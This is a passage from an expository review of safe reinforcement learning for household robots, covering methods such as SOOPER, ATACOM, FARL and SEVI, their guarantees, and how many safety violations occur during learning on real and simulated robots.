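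The safety proof seems to need only part of this assumption, that the prior meets the budget from the start of an episode and that Q never underestimates the prior's cost after that. The comparison with the best policy matters more for learning, because it stops the handover rule from permanently blocking good behaviour. A weak prior would therefore mostly limit what a home robot can learn, but an overconfident model could cause accidents.

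Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would cover only expected cost. With a budget of 1, it would permit the policy from the CVaR example, which has a cost of 10 on five trips in 100. The uncertainty penalty protects against gaps in the robot's knowledge, but not against rare bad outcomes whose probability is already known. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits that hold with high probability in particular states.

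### Results in simulation and on a race car

The main simulated test of SOOPER used five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a simple point-shaped robot that must avoid vases and hazard zones. The physics during online learning differed from the physics used to train the priors. Wendl and colleagues trained the priors with an extra cost wherever randomised simulators predicted different outcomes. SOOPER's highest recorded average cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, its final reward matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within the budget. The competing methods, which included CRPO and a Lagrangian method, started from the same priors.

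Several further tests varied the starting conditions:

- **Offline data.** Starting from a prior trained on two million recorded steps, SOOPER stayed within the budget and earned more than every competitor.
- **Camera images.** It learned to balance a pole on a cart from stacks of three 64 × 64 greyscale images, again within the budget and with near-optimal reward.
- **Disturbances.** Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the priors had trained without them. Average costs still met the limits on all five tasks.
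- **Different priors.** On a harder version of the vase task, three priors with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal policies within the budget.

Another test showed that the prior helps with learning as well as safety. The point-shaped robot had to reach a goal half the original size, starting from a prior trained on the larger goal. With a hand-written backup that only braked, it met the constraint but learned more slowly. When the learning policy started from scratch, it failed to master the task in 200 episodes, even with the prior as its backup. For a home robot, stopping is an easy backup to write, but it doesn't show the robot how to do a chore.

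SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior came from a simulator, and it continued to learn from the car's own driving. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the prior's reward by the end of training, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget.

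This is stronger evidence for a home than any simulation, because a physical machine changed its own policy while it was moving. But the car could hit tyres and still stay within the budget, because the amount each contact used depended on the car's kinetic energy, and a gentle bump used very little. The car had only two controls, steering and throttle, and relied on a motion-capture system to track it. The tyres didn't move, and nobody walked across the track.

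### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like ActSafe and SOOPER can be too conservative and that their exploration bonuses need careful tuning. The paper's alternative, SBSRL, draws a finite number of possible dynamics models and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in every one. If at least one model is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy is safe in reality too.

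They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint that each new policy must be expected to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward meets this constraint, the robot uses it. Otherwise, the robot has to choose a more informative policy. When no safe policy can meet the constraint, the robot has little left to learn and stops exploring.

The theoretical number of models, M, must be at least

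ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the allowed chance of failure, n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics can be from the prior model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. Even with φ = 0, B = 1 and δ = 5%, M is 21 for four state variables and about 18 billion for 45. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples work in practice. The practical version on their race car, whose observations had 45 dimensions, used an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't explain its safety.

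On the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. It also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. Applying the constraint only to the average model led to violations on both tasks. The race car began with a policy trained on recorded driving, then improved while staying within the limit in three repetitions. When its planner used the average of the cost predictions instead of all of them, the car incurred higher costs.

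ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all support the conclusion that planning for the average model is unsafe when data are scarce. But Yarden As and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote all three papers, and both hardware tests used a small race car. An independent test on a robot arm handling breakable objects would provide much stronger evidence about homes.

### Does caution stop the robot from learning?

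A robot that avoids everything uncertain might never find out that the stem grip is better. *Cumulative regret* measures the resulting loss by adding up the differences between the best feasible policy's expected return and that of each policy the robot uses. If the best policy clears 12 dishes a session and the robot's first three policies average 8, 9 and 11, the cumulative regret is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

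For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove that after N episodes the regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

apart from constants. Γ, the *maximal information gain*, measures how much the data could possibly reveal about the dynamics. If Γ were constant, quadrupling the number of sessions would at most double the total regret, so the average loss per session would halve. The robot would lose fewer and fewer dishes to its own caution.

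The proof divides the loss into a part that comes from planning with an imperfect model and a part that comes from unnecessary handovers, which happen when the robot proposes a safe action but the uncertainty penalty pushes the total over the budget. Both parts shrink as the model improves, and the exploration bonus steers the robot towards data that improve the model. The proof also requires the best policy to stay strictly below the budget, because otherwise any remaining uncertainty would keep triggering handovers.

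Γ isn't constant in practice, and its growth matters because the bound raises it to a high power. If Γ grows faster than roughly N^(1/7), the bound grows faster than N and no longer shows that the average loss shrinks. Γ can grow slowly enough when the dynamics are very smooth, but it may not in a kitchen where objects slip, tip and break.

ActSafe and SBSRL have weaker guarantees about learning than SOOPER. Their guarantees cover only the final policy, so the robot could do its chores badly while exploring. They also compare that policy only with those the robot can reach through safe intermediate steps. Carrying plates one at a time and carrying a stack on a tray may both be safe, but if every gradual change from one to the other drops plates, the robot may never learn to use the tray. SOOPER's guarantee covers the whole learning period and isn't limited to policies reachable in this way,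 but it relies on the stronger assumption about the prior.

In SOOPER's experiments, a larger uncertainty penalty made the robot meet its safety limit more consistently but earn somewhat less reward. The exploration bonus worked best at an intermediate value. The robot failed to widen its range of safe behaviour when the bonus was too small, and spent early episodes gathering information instead of doing the task when it was too large. Finding the best value took repeated training runs, which are easy to repeat in simulation but would each put a household's belongings at risk if done in a home.

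The regret results also assume that learning happens in separate episodes, with a reset after each one. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without resets as an open problem. In a home, the robot has to start each attempt from whatever state the last one ended in.

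## How can an unsafe action be replaced before the robot takes it?

A safety filter sits between a robot's policy and its motors. It checks each proposed command and changes or replaces any that would break a limit. SOOPER's handover rule enforces a budget on expected cost, so it still permits harmful steps as long as the average cost stays low. Other filters try to prevent every harmful step. Some of these learn from examples of failure, while others require equations for the robot and its limits.

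### A critic and a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (2020) splits control of the robot between two policies. The task policy is trained to maximise reward without accounting for danger, while the recovery policy steers the robot back to safety. A safety critic, Q(s, a), estimates the chance that the robot will violate a constraint after taking action a in state s. If this estimate is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Suppose ε is 10% and the task policy is about to tilt a tray of glasses. If the critic estimates a 25% chance of breakage, the recovery policy takes over and might level the tray.

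The threshold ε is hard to choose because its effect depends on how heavily the critic discounts distant failures. Critics usually apply a discount factor γ, so a failure that is certain to happen in k steps scores γᵏ. With ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the recovery policy takes control 11 steps before the failure, or about a fifth of a second at 50 commands a second. With γ = 0.99, it takes control 119 steps before, or 2.4 seconds. Puze Liu's talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* lists the need to tune the threshold for each task as a weakness of safety critics. Liu's alternative critic predicts the probability of staying safe, which ranges from 0 to 1 for every task.

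A safety critic can work without equations for the robot's motion, but it needs examples of failure. *Recovery RL* takes them from offline data before the task policy starts to learn. For the dish-clearing robot, someone would have to break glasses in a laboratory or a simulator, and the critic might still misjudge the glasses in a particular home.

The method outperformed five earlier ones on six simulated tasks. Its trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better in simulation and three times better in physical experiments, where a robot avoided obstacles using camera images. A household would want to know successes and violations separately, because a robot could also score three times better by succeeding three times as often with just as many violations. FARL, a newer method covered in the next section, also uses a critic and a recovery policy.

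### Control barrier functions

Designers who can write the limit as an equation don't have to learn it from failures. A *control barrier function*, h(s), measures how far the robot is from a limit. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as the remaining distance shrinks. If every command satisfies this condition, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, call this property forward invariance. The rule that Mestres and colleagues apply to policy updates works in the same way, with the unused part of the cost budget in place of distance.

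Suppose a robot's hand is z metres above a table and the filter controls its vertical speed u directly. With h = z, the condition becomes

u ≥ −αz

If α is 2 per second, the hand may descend at up to 1 metre per second at a height of 50 centimetres, 20 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres, and 2 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre. If the policy outputs a descent speed of 50 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 20. The filter does not change descents within the limit or upward movements. A hand that starts at height z₀ and always descends at the maximum permitted speed is at height z₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it gets ever closer to the table without touching it. A robot that has to put down a plate therefore needs a different limit, such as one on contact speed.

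A real arm has many joints and limits, so the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies all the conditions. This requires a model of how commands move the robot, the position of everything the limits involve, and information about what the motors can do. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to motors with limited power and to cases where a command affects the distance only indirectly, as when motors control acceleration.

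The filter also has to run fast enough. With α at 60 per second, the hand could descend at 6 metres per second from a height of 10 centimetres. At 50 commands a second, that speed would cover 12 centimetres between checks, so the hand would hit the table before the next one.

### ATACOM

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", converts every command from the policy into a safe movement, so the robot can explore with random commands. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) set out the theory and tested it on a real robot.

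A *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface, possibly with many dimensions. Its *tangent space* at a point consists of the directions that run along the surface there. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by ATACOM's developers, explains that a point on a sphere stays on the sphere if it always moves in a tangent direction.

Staying above a table is different, because the hand can be at any safe height. ATACOM therefore adds a *slack variable*, μ, which records the distance left before the limit. For the table, μ = z. On a graph of z against μ, the safe points form a diagonal line that starts at zero, and this line is the constraint manifold. Moving along it changes z and μ together. The designers make μ change more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the hand must slow down too. In one version of the method, this gives

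actual speed = proposed speed × βz / √(1 + (βz)²)

where β sets how close the hand gets before it slows noticeably. With β = 10 per metre, a proposed descent of 50 centimetres per second becomes 49 at a height of half a metre, 35 at 10 centimetres and 5 at 1 centimetre. Sideways movement is unaffected, because it doesn't bring the hand any closer to the table.

ATACOM also corrects for movement that the robot's command didn't cause, such as an obstacle coming closer, and pushes the robot back if an error carries it past a limit. It doesn't need a safe starting policy, a backup policy or an optimisation at every step. But the designers have to supply the robot's dynamics and write each limit as a smooth function.

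Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with a control barrier filter on a simulated drone. ATACOM was safer and handled disturbances better. They attribute this to the way it adjusts commands gradually near a limit. However, they developed ATACOM themselves, and a better-tuned barrier filter might have done better.

### Learning air hockey on a real robot

In the main test, a seven-jointed KUKA arm learned to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. ATACOM enforced 21 limits, which kept the joints within their ranges, the mallet on the table and away from its edges, and the rest of the arm clear of the table. The policy first learned in simulation, where it scored in about 87% of attempts. On the real robot, it scored in 12% at first and in 71% after 3,000 practice episodes over about 24 hours. A conventional planning program scored in 30%.

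With 100 attempts in each evaluation, the rise from 12% to 71% is far too large to be due to chance. But after the first 500 episodes, or roughly four hours, the policy performed worse than at the start because value estimates learned in simulation were misleading on the real table. A filter can keep a home robot within its limits while the robot gets worse at its job.

These percentages are success rates and don't measure how often the robot broke a limit. Liu and colleagues report that the largest violation was close to zero, but only for the evaluation runs. They give no count of violations for the 3,000 practice episodes between evaluations, although they describe the method as ensuring safety at every step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn a fast task with a safety filter, but weaker evidence about how many violations occur during learning.

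The laboratory also differed from a home. The limits protected the arm and a table whose position the researchers knew exactly. A second robot with a suction gripper put the puck back after each attempt, and the task involved nothing fragile.

### Holding a cup beside a person

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a test closer to household work. A TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, had to hold a cup upright while sharing its workspace with a person. Liu and colleagues report that ATACOM allowed the robot to avoid colliding with the person. A short series of trials without a collision would be weak evidence of safety, though, because a robot that collided in 11% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 without one.

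The policy had also been trained before the test with the person. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers using ATACOM had put only pre-trained policies on real robots before the air-hockey experiment. The test is therefore evidence about running a finished policy near people, not about exploring near them.

A neural network estimates the distance between the robot and the person's body. Such networks can be unreliable far from their training examples, so the method gradually switches to a simple distance from a central point. Liu notes that the training data must still cover a wide variety of human and robot movements.

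### Moving away from a limit

Ordinary ATACOM slows movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. If the hand in the table example is 1 centimetre up and tries to rise at 50 centimetres per second, it rises at only 5 centimetres per second. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a remedy called ATACOM-DC. It first calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit, then applies ATACOM only to the limits the robot is approaching. The hand can then rise from the table at full speed, but would still slow down as it approached a wall.

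Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation on two air-hockey robots and a drone, with 15 training runs for each method. When the limits were known in advance, the robots learned faster with the change and generally performed better by the end of training. Violations were usually fewer or about the same, except early in training, when the less restricted robots moved around more. A robot that learned from scratch in a home would go through that early stage there. The researchers point out that violations were close to zero with every version of ATACOM, and that a robot that can quickly leave a dangerous area spends less time there later.

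Limits can also make learning easier. The standard algorithm without ATACOM couldn't learn the KUKA task at all, because it had no information about the limits.

### Filtering a trained policy

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a barrier filter only after training. Their method, also published in July, works with acceleration, since a moving arm can't stop instantly. For the hand above the table, the condition would be

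d²z/dt² ≥ −λ(dz/dt) − (λ²/4)z

where λ sets how early the hand must brake. With λ = 4 per second, a hand 10 centimetres up and descending at 20 centimetres per second must slow down by at least 40 centimetres per second every second. The real filter applies such conditions to joint positions and to collisions between parts of the robot, and it also limits joint speeds and motor torques.

On a seven-jointed Kinova arm, the filter made no measurable difference to ordinary reaching movements. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered a shutdown, while the filtered arm stayed within its limits.

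A walking Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints was a harder test. One version of the filter stayed as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce. The table shows violations per second over about a minute on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Closest torque | Closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
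| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut total violations by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations. Joint-speed violations fell only slightly with one version and rose with the other. Even the better version allowed nearly 50 violations a minute, although none occurred in simulation.

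All these limits protect the robot. In simulated trials at high walking speed, the filter eliminated limit violations and raised the median time before a trial ended from 2.59 seconds to about 3 seconds, but every filtered trial ended in a fall. Muraccioli and colleagues consider a fall a physically acceptable alternative to breaking a joint limit, but it may not be acceptable in a home, where the robot could fall on someone.

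### Does a filter make exploration safe?

A filter can enforce only the limits its designers have written. One that keeps the hand above the table won't protect a wine glass on it unless the glass has its own limit. Some harms, such as frightening a cat, have no known equation on which to base a limit. Liu acknowledges that designers have to set ATACOM's constraints in advance and verify them for each task.

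The robot could learn the constraints instead. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by predicting future violations and limiting their conditional value at risk (CVaR). But the robot has to visit unsafe states to learn where they are, so training directly on real robots remains difficult.

The filter's model of the robot also has to be accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM the wrong maximum speed for the robot. When the speed was too low, violations were generally rarer but the robot played less well. When it was too high, violations increased because the motors couldn't carry out the corrections. Even with an accurate model, 0.1% of training episodes included a violation, mainly because of tracking errors and the delay between commands. At 50 trips a day, that would be one trip with a violation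 every 20 days. The H1's official model was off by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, so Muraccioli and colleagues corrected it by hand and used a program that estimates unexplained forces.

Both teams reply that, in theory, limited errors cause limited violations. In the first table example, suppose the hand can descend up to 2 centimetres per second faster than the filter expects. With α = 2 per second, it can go at most 2 / 2 = 1 centimetre past the limit, so designers could set the limit 1 centimetre above the real table. But they have to know the largest possible error, and a small margin won't help if the camera misses the table entirely. Some filters adapt to changed dynamics, as a later section explains.

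People moving around the robot are harder to allow for. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot cross a space with ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns, at speeds up to the robot's own maximum. When the filter had the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of episodes. The success rate fell to 64% when the filter estimated velocities from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Some failures may have been timeouts rather than collisions, but the results suggest that even a mathematically correct filter could let a robot hit a running toddler if the camera measures the child's speed badly.

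Sometimes no safe action exists. The first table rule allows the hand to descend at 1 metre per second from a height of 50 centimetres. If a heavy pot limits its braking to 0.8 metres per second every second, the hand needs more than 60 centimetres to stop, so no command can stop it from hitting the table. A filter can include braking limits, but its conditions may then conflict. In the H1's simulated walks over uneven ground, such conflicts occurred at a rate of about 5% with one version of the filter and 11% with the other. Muraccioli and colleagues fell back on damping the joints or on the original policy with limited torque. ATACOM instead computes a compromise between the limits. In a home, a better rule would put people's safety first, much as Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking collision avoidance above motor limits.

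A robot can also avoid every immediate danger and still end up trapped. Robohub compares this to prey that dodges each predator until it is surrounded. A home robot might back away from a child until it is against a wall with a dog beside it. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a limit on cumulative cost so that the policy learns to avoid such situations, but this would bring back the problem of violations during learning.

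Finally, the policy may come to depend on the filter. ATACOM's learning algorithm records the policy's original command, not the slower movement the robot makes. Near the table, the policy might learn to command a descent of 50 centimetres per second because the filter slows the hand to 5. If somebody switched off the filter, the same command would slam the hand into the table. The simplest remedy is to keep the filter on whenever the robot operates, which works as long as the filter keeps working. But a manufacturer that later changed the filter's settings would also change what the policy's commands do, so it would need to test the two together again.

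## How many violations occur while a robot learns?

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions that may not hold in a kitchen, so it matters how many harmful events occur when robots practise. In counts by several research teams, the best methods cut these events on physical robots by more than half, and by 96% in one set of household tasks, but none eliminated them. The teams counted different things, from falls to single unsafe movements, so their results don't show which method is safest.

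### FARL's critic and recovery policy

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) focus on failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Their method, FARL, fine-tunes a policy that can already do part of a task. Like *Recovery RL*, it combines a safety critic with a recovery policy.

The task policy, recovery policy and critic all learn from demonstrations before the robot starts to practise. The task policy learns from successful runs, the recovery policy from runs that escape a near-failure, and the critic from both failed and successful runs. For the physical robot, each of the three kinds of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes of remote control, so a person spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. The critic and recovery policy then stay frozen while the task policy keeps learning. Li and colleagues froze the recovery policy because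 they had little failure data, and they found that this made exploration safer.

The critic is a *world model*, here a dynamics model that also predicts violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the world model imagines that policy running for the next H steps, estimates the chance of a violation at each one, and adds up the estimates:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

If C exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the robot is pushing a glass towards a wall, γ is 0.9, and the estimates for the current step and the next three are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Then C is 0.081 + 0.219 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the recovery policy takes over while the glass is still clear of the wall.

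Predicting the future step by step seems to reduce failures. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a critic like the one in *Recovery RL*, which outputs a single estimate for the whole future, failures in simulation rose by 14% to 92%. The largest rise was in a task with a rolling ball, and the smallest was well within the variation between training runs.

### FailureBench

Li and colleagues also built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to push a puck without sending it out of bounds, knock a ball into a goal under the same rule, push a fragile object around a wall, and push an object past a vase. They compared FARL with Uni-O4, which fine-tunes a policy without a safety critic or recovery policy.

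Over a million steps of practice, FARL reduced the number of failed episodes by 43.6% on average. That still left 951 with the puck, 879 with the ball, 3,393 with the fragile object and 1,915 with the vase. In Li and colleagues' other tests, the physical robot ran at five commands a second. At that speed, a million steps would take 56 hours, and the robot would lose the ball about every four minutes and hit the wall with the fragile object about once a minute.

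FARL also earned far more reward than three constrained methods that fine-tuned the same starting policy. The table shows the average return at the end.

| Task | FARL | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 4,594 | 421 | 95 | 156 |
| Ball | 2,277 | 405 | 599 | 693 |
| Fragile object | 3,220 | 269 | −279 | −995 |
| Vase | 1,227 | 544 | 456 | 47 |

According to Li and colleagues, careful tuning did not close the gap. They suspect that the constrained methods push the policy away from the situations covered by its demonstrations, so it loses the skills it started with. But FARL also had recovery and failure demonstrations, which the other methods don't use. Li and colleagues report only returns for the other methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether those methods gave up reward for fewer failures.

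Constrained methods don't always keep violations within their budget. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 to walk and gave CPO a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode, and over all of training it fell more than twice as often as ordinary PPO. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded its budget, though it fell about a quarter less often than PPO.

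### Fifty episodes on a real arm

A physical Franka arm trained with FARL for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. It had an average of 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4. Li and colleagues counted any collision with the wall as a breakage, though the objects weren't actually fragile.

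The 73.1% refers to state-action pairs, meaning the individual steps at which the robot was in a failure. This unit can mislead unless every episode stopped at its first failure. Suppose one robot has ten collisions of ten steps each, and another has nine collisions of three steps each. The second robot has 73% fewer failure steps (27 instead of 100), but if every collision broke a glass, it would break only one fewer. A shorter collision would be a real improvement for a trapped arm, but usually not for a glass.

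Li and colleagues also report that FARL's return was 11.3% higher on average after practice than before. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%. FARL still finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but partly because it had started ahead on all three, and the two methods' results overlapped considerably. The hardware trials are therefore much stronger evidence that FARL reduces failures than that it speeds up learning.

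### Are safe actions also better actions?

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why avoiding failures should improve performance too. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return the robot can expect from it than from the policy's average choice in the same situation. Their theorem has the form

FARL's improvement ≥ baseline's improvement + p δ (1 − ε) − error

where p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, δ is how much higher the average advantage of safe actions is than that of risky ones, and ε is the chance that the recovery policy's action is itself unsafe. The error term shrinks with ε. If p is 0.1, δ is 5 and ε is 0.02, correcting the risky actions adds 0.49 before the error.

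The theorem assumes that δ is positive. That is reasonable in FailureBench, where a ball that leaves the table can't reach the goal. But the dish-clearing robot clears more dishes when it carries them fast, so its riskier actions have a higher advantage. Replacing them would lower its return, and the theorem doesn't cover such cases.

The proof also assumes that the recovery policy's safe actions are no worse than the average safe action. A recovery policy that always backed away from the table could break this assumption, since it would be very safe but clear no dishes. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only return and does not bound the number of failures.

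FARL also trains on the recovery policy's actions, although its update algorithm, PPO, assumes that the policy being improved chose every action in the data. Daneshmand and colleagues show that the update is biased when another policy chose some of them. Their method leaves those steps out of the main calculation and separately imitates the recovery actions that succeeded. In simulation, a version with the biased update and without the other improvements fell 3.4 to 11 times as often as the full method. They didn't test FARL.

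### SafeMimic in household tasks

FARL's tasks took place at a fixed table, while *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) used a Tiago++, a robot with arms on a wheeled base, for seven chores that included loading an oven, filling a pot and putting food in a refrigerator. The robot works out the sequence of movements from one video of a person doing the chore. It then has to adapt them because its arm and gripper differ from a human's. Copying the person's movements directly never completed a whole chore.

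To adapt a movement, the robot samples variations of it and checks each one with a group of safety critics. Each critic predicts one kind of problem, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The critics are trained in simulation, so the real robot doesn't need to cause accidents to train them. However, their predictions may be wrong for hazards that the simulator models badly (see the next section). If no variation looks safe, the robot reverses its last movement and tries another route. If it still finds no solution after about 50 actions, it goes back and chooses a different grip. It learned to lower a saucepan into a sink this way, because copying the person's grip would have made its arm hit the edge.

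A person watched the robot and flagged unsafe actions, which made up 0.6% of its actions when it explored with the critics and 14.2% without them. Bahety and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 13.6%, which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 96%. The robot's success rate was at least 40% on every chore and 100% on some.

If each action has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a robot that tries 50 actions has a 26% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. Some chores had several stages that needed exploration, and a manipulation stage took 15 minutes on average. The robot can close a drawer by reversing the movement that opened it, but it can't undo dropping a jar this way.

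How effective the critics look in this study also depends on what is counted. When the robot simply copied the person, the critics cut unsafe actions from 13.4% to 0.5%, a 27-fold difference. But Bahety and colleagues state that the robot without critics needed 82% more human interventions, which is less than a twofold difference unless the 82% is another difference in percentage points.

### Counts from longer practice

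The clearest count of violations on a real robot comes from a task less typical of homes. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka arm to plug a USB connector into a computer's motherboard. They ran three three-hour training sessions for each method and counted every time the robot entered a forbidden area or pressed too hard. A continuous failure counted as one event, however long it lasted.

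SERL, a widely used system for reinforcement learning on real robots, averaged 56 unsafe events per session without a recovery policy. Adding a recovery policy and an ordinary safety critic reduced this to 35. SEVI averaged 15, still about one every 12 minutes, and had the highest final success rate, at 83%.

SEVI's critic estimates both the risk of an action and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate:

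uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

where ν is the strength of the evidence and α and β describe the spread of outcomes. Doubling the evidence halves the uncertainty if the spread stays the same. The recovery policy takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. With the same critic but no check on uncertainty, the robot averaged 32 events, so almost all of SEVI's advantage came from recognising when it didn't know enough.

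When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, the critic detected 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%. The count of 15 comes from sessions in which the task setup stayed the same, whereas a kitchen counter changes over the course of a day.

Another approach is to restrict what the robot can try. In *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025), a simulated Tiago robot first discovered a set of movements, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and abrupt commands. The real robot then learned by choosing from these movements instead of controlling its motors directly, making a new choice about every five seconds. The simulator could be crude because the robot learned the task in the real world.

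In 50 minutes of practice per task, SLAC had one violation while learning to wipe a whiteboard, four when there was an obstacle in front of the board, and none while pushing rubbish into a tray or sweeping it into a bag. SERL had 45 violations over the four tasks and never succeeded in its final tests. RLPD, which started with data from simulation, had 130 violations and succeeded in 9 of 40 tests, while SLAC succeeded in 33. SERL had fewer violations than RLPD despite failing every test, so a low count alone doesn't show that a robot explores well.

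Hu and colleagues don't define exactly what they counted as a violation or say whether a long collision counted once. They give only one count per task for each method. The gap between 5 and 130 is too large to be due to chance alone, but the smaller gaps between individual tasks are less certain.

### Failures before the count begins

Safety critics and recovery policies often learn from failures that happen before the robot starts to practise its task. For FARL's hardware tests, people deliberately steered the arm into failures. For the simulated ones, Li and colleagues added noise to the starting policy and kept the runs that failed, collecting 20,000 to 200,000 steps of failure data per task. The violation totals don't include any of these failures.

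Daneshmand and colleagues calculated how their simulation results change when falls from training the recovery policy are included. Their Go1 robot fell 830 times while learning to walk, against 17,458 times with ordinary PPO, a 21-fold reduction. But it had already fallen 5,469 times while training its recovery policy. With those falls included, the reduction was only 2.8-fold. For a simulated robot called Ant, the reduction shrank from 43-fold to twofold, and for HalfCheetah, the simplest of the three robots, from 255-fold to 21-fold.

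For a household, the smaller figures may be too pessimistic. A manufacturer could train one recovery policy in a laboratory and install it in thousands of robots, so a family would never see most of the failures. When Daneshmand and colleagues spread the early falls over 40 training runs, the reduction in the Go1's falls rose again to 18-fold. But this works only if the same recovery policy is good enough everywhere. In another simulated task, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having none.

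### The counts side by side

The table collects the main results. The first five rows come from physical robots. The fifth, from *UniIntervene*, measures how much a person had to help, compared with HiL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot while it learns.

| Study | Robot and tasks | Amount of training | Unit counted | Baseline | Result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
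| Li and colleagues | Franka arm, two pushing tasks and one kicking task | 50 episodes per task | steps in failure | Uni-O4 | 73.1% fewer | a long failure may count many times |
| Bahety and colleagues | Tiago++, seven household chores | five trials per chore | share of actions flagged as unsafe | 14.2% | 0.6% | depends on the observer and the length of an action |
| Shithil and Liu | Franka arm, USB insertion | three hours, repeated three times | unsafe events per session | 56 (SERL) | 15 | only force and forbidden areas count |
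| Hu and colleagues | Tiago, two wiping and two sweeping tasks | 50 minutes per task | violations over all four tasks | 45 (SERL), 130 (RLPD) | 5 | no exact definition of a violation |
| *UniIntervene* | UR7e arm, five tasks | three runs per task | share of steps under human control | HiL-SERL | 57% lower | measures help, not harm |
| Li and colleagues | simulated arm, four tasks | one million steps per task | episodes with a failure | Uni-O4 | 43.6% fewer, 879 to 3,393 left | simulation |
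| Daneshmand and colleagues | simulated Go1, walking | 16 million steps | falls | 17,458 (PPO) | 830, or 6,299 with earlier falls | simulation, and only falls count |

Each result can be compared with its own baseline but not with the other rows, because the tasks differ. SEVI's 15 events in three hours came from a robot working around delicate electronics, while SLAC's five violations in 200 minutes came from one sweeping rubbish off a table. SERL appears in both rows, but its averages of about 19 events an hour in one study and 14 in the other also come from different tasks.

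Converting everything to violations per hour wouldn't solve this, because robots also differ in how often they have a chance to cause harm. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that tests finished policies in simulation, records each time a safety rule applies. In one group of tasks, rules about collisions and contact applied 8 to 19 times per episode, but the rule about letting go of objects safely applied only about twice. The most frequent type of harm per episode was therefore not always the one that the robot handled worst. A household needs to know both the rate per opportunity, which reveals weak skills, and the rate per day, which shows how much damage to expect.

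### What fifty clean episodes prove

Suppose a robot completes 50 practice episodes without a failure. If the chance of failure is p in every episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

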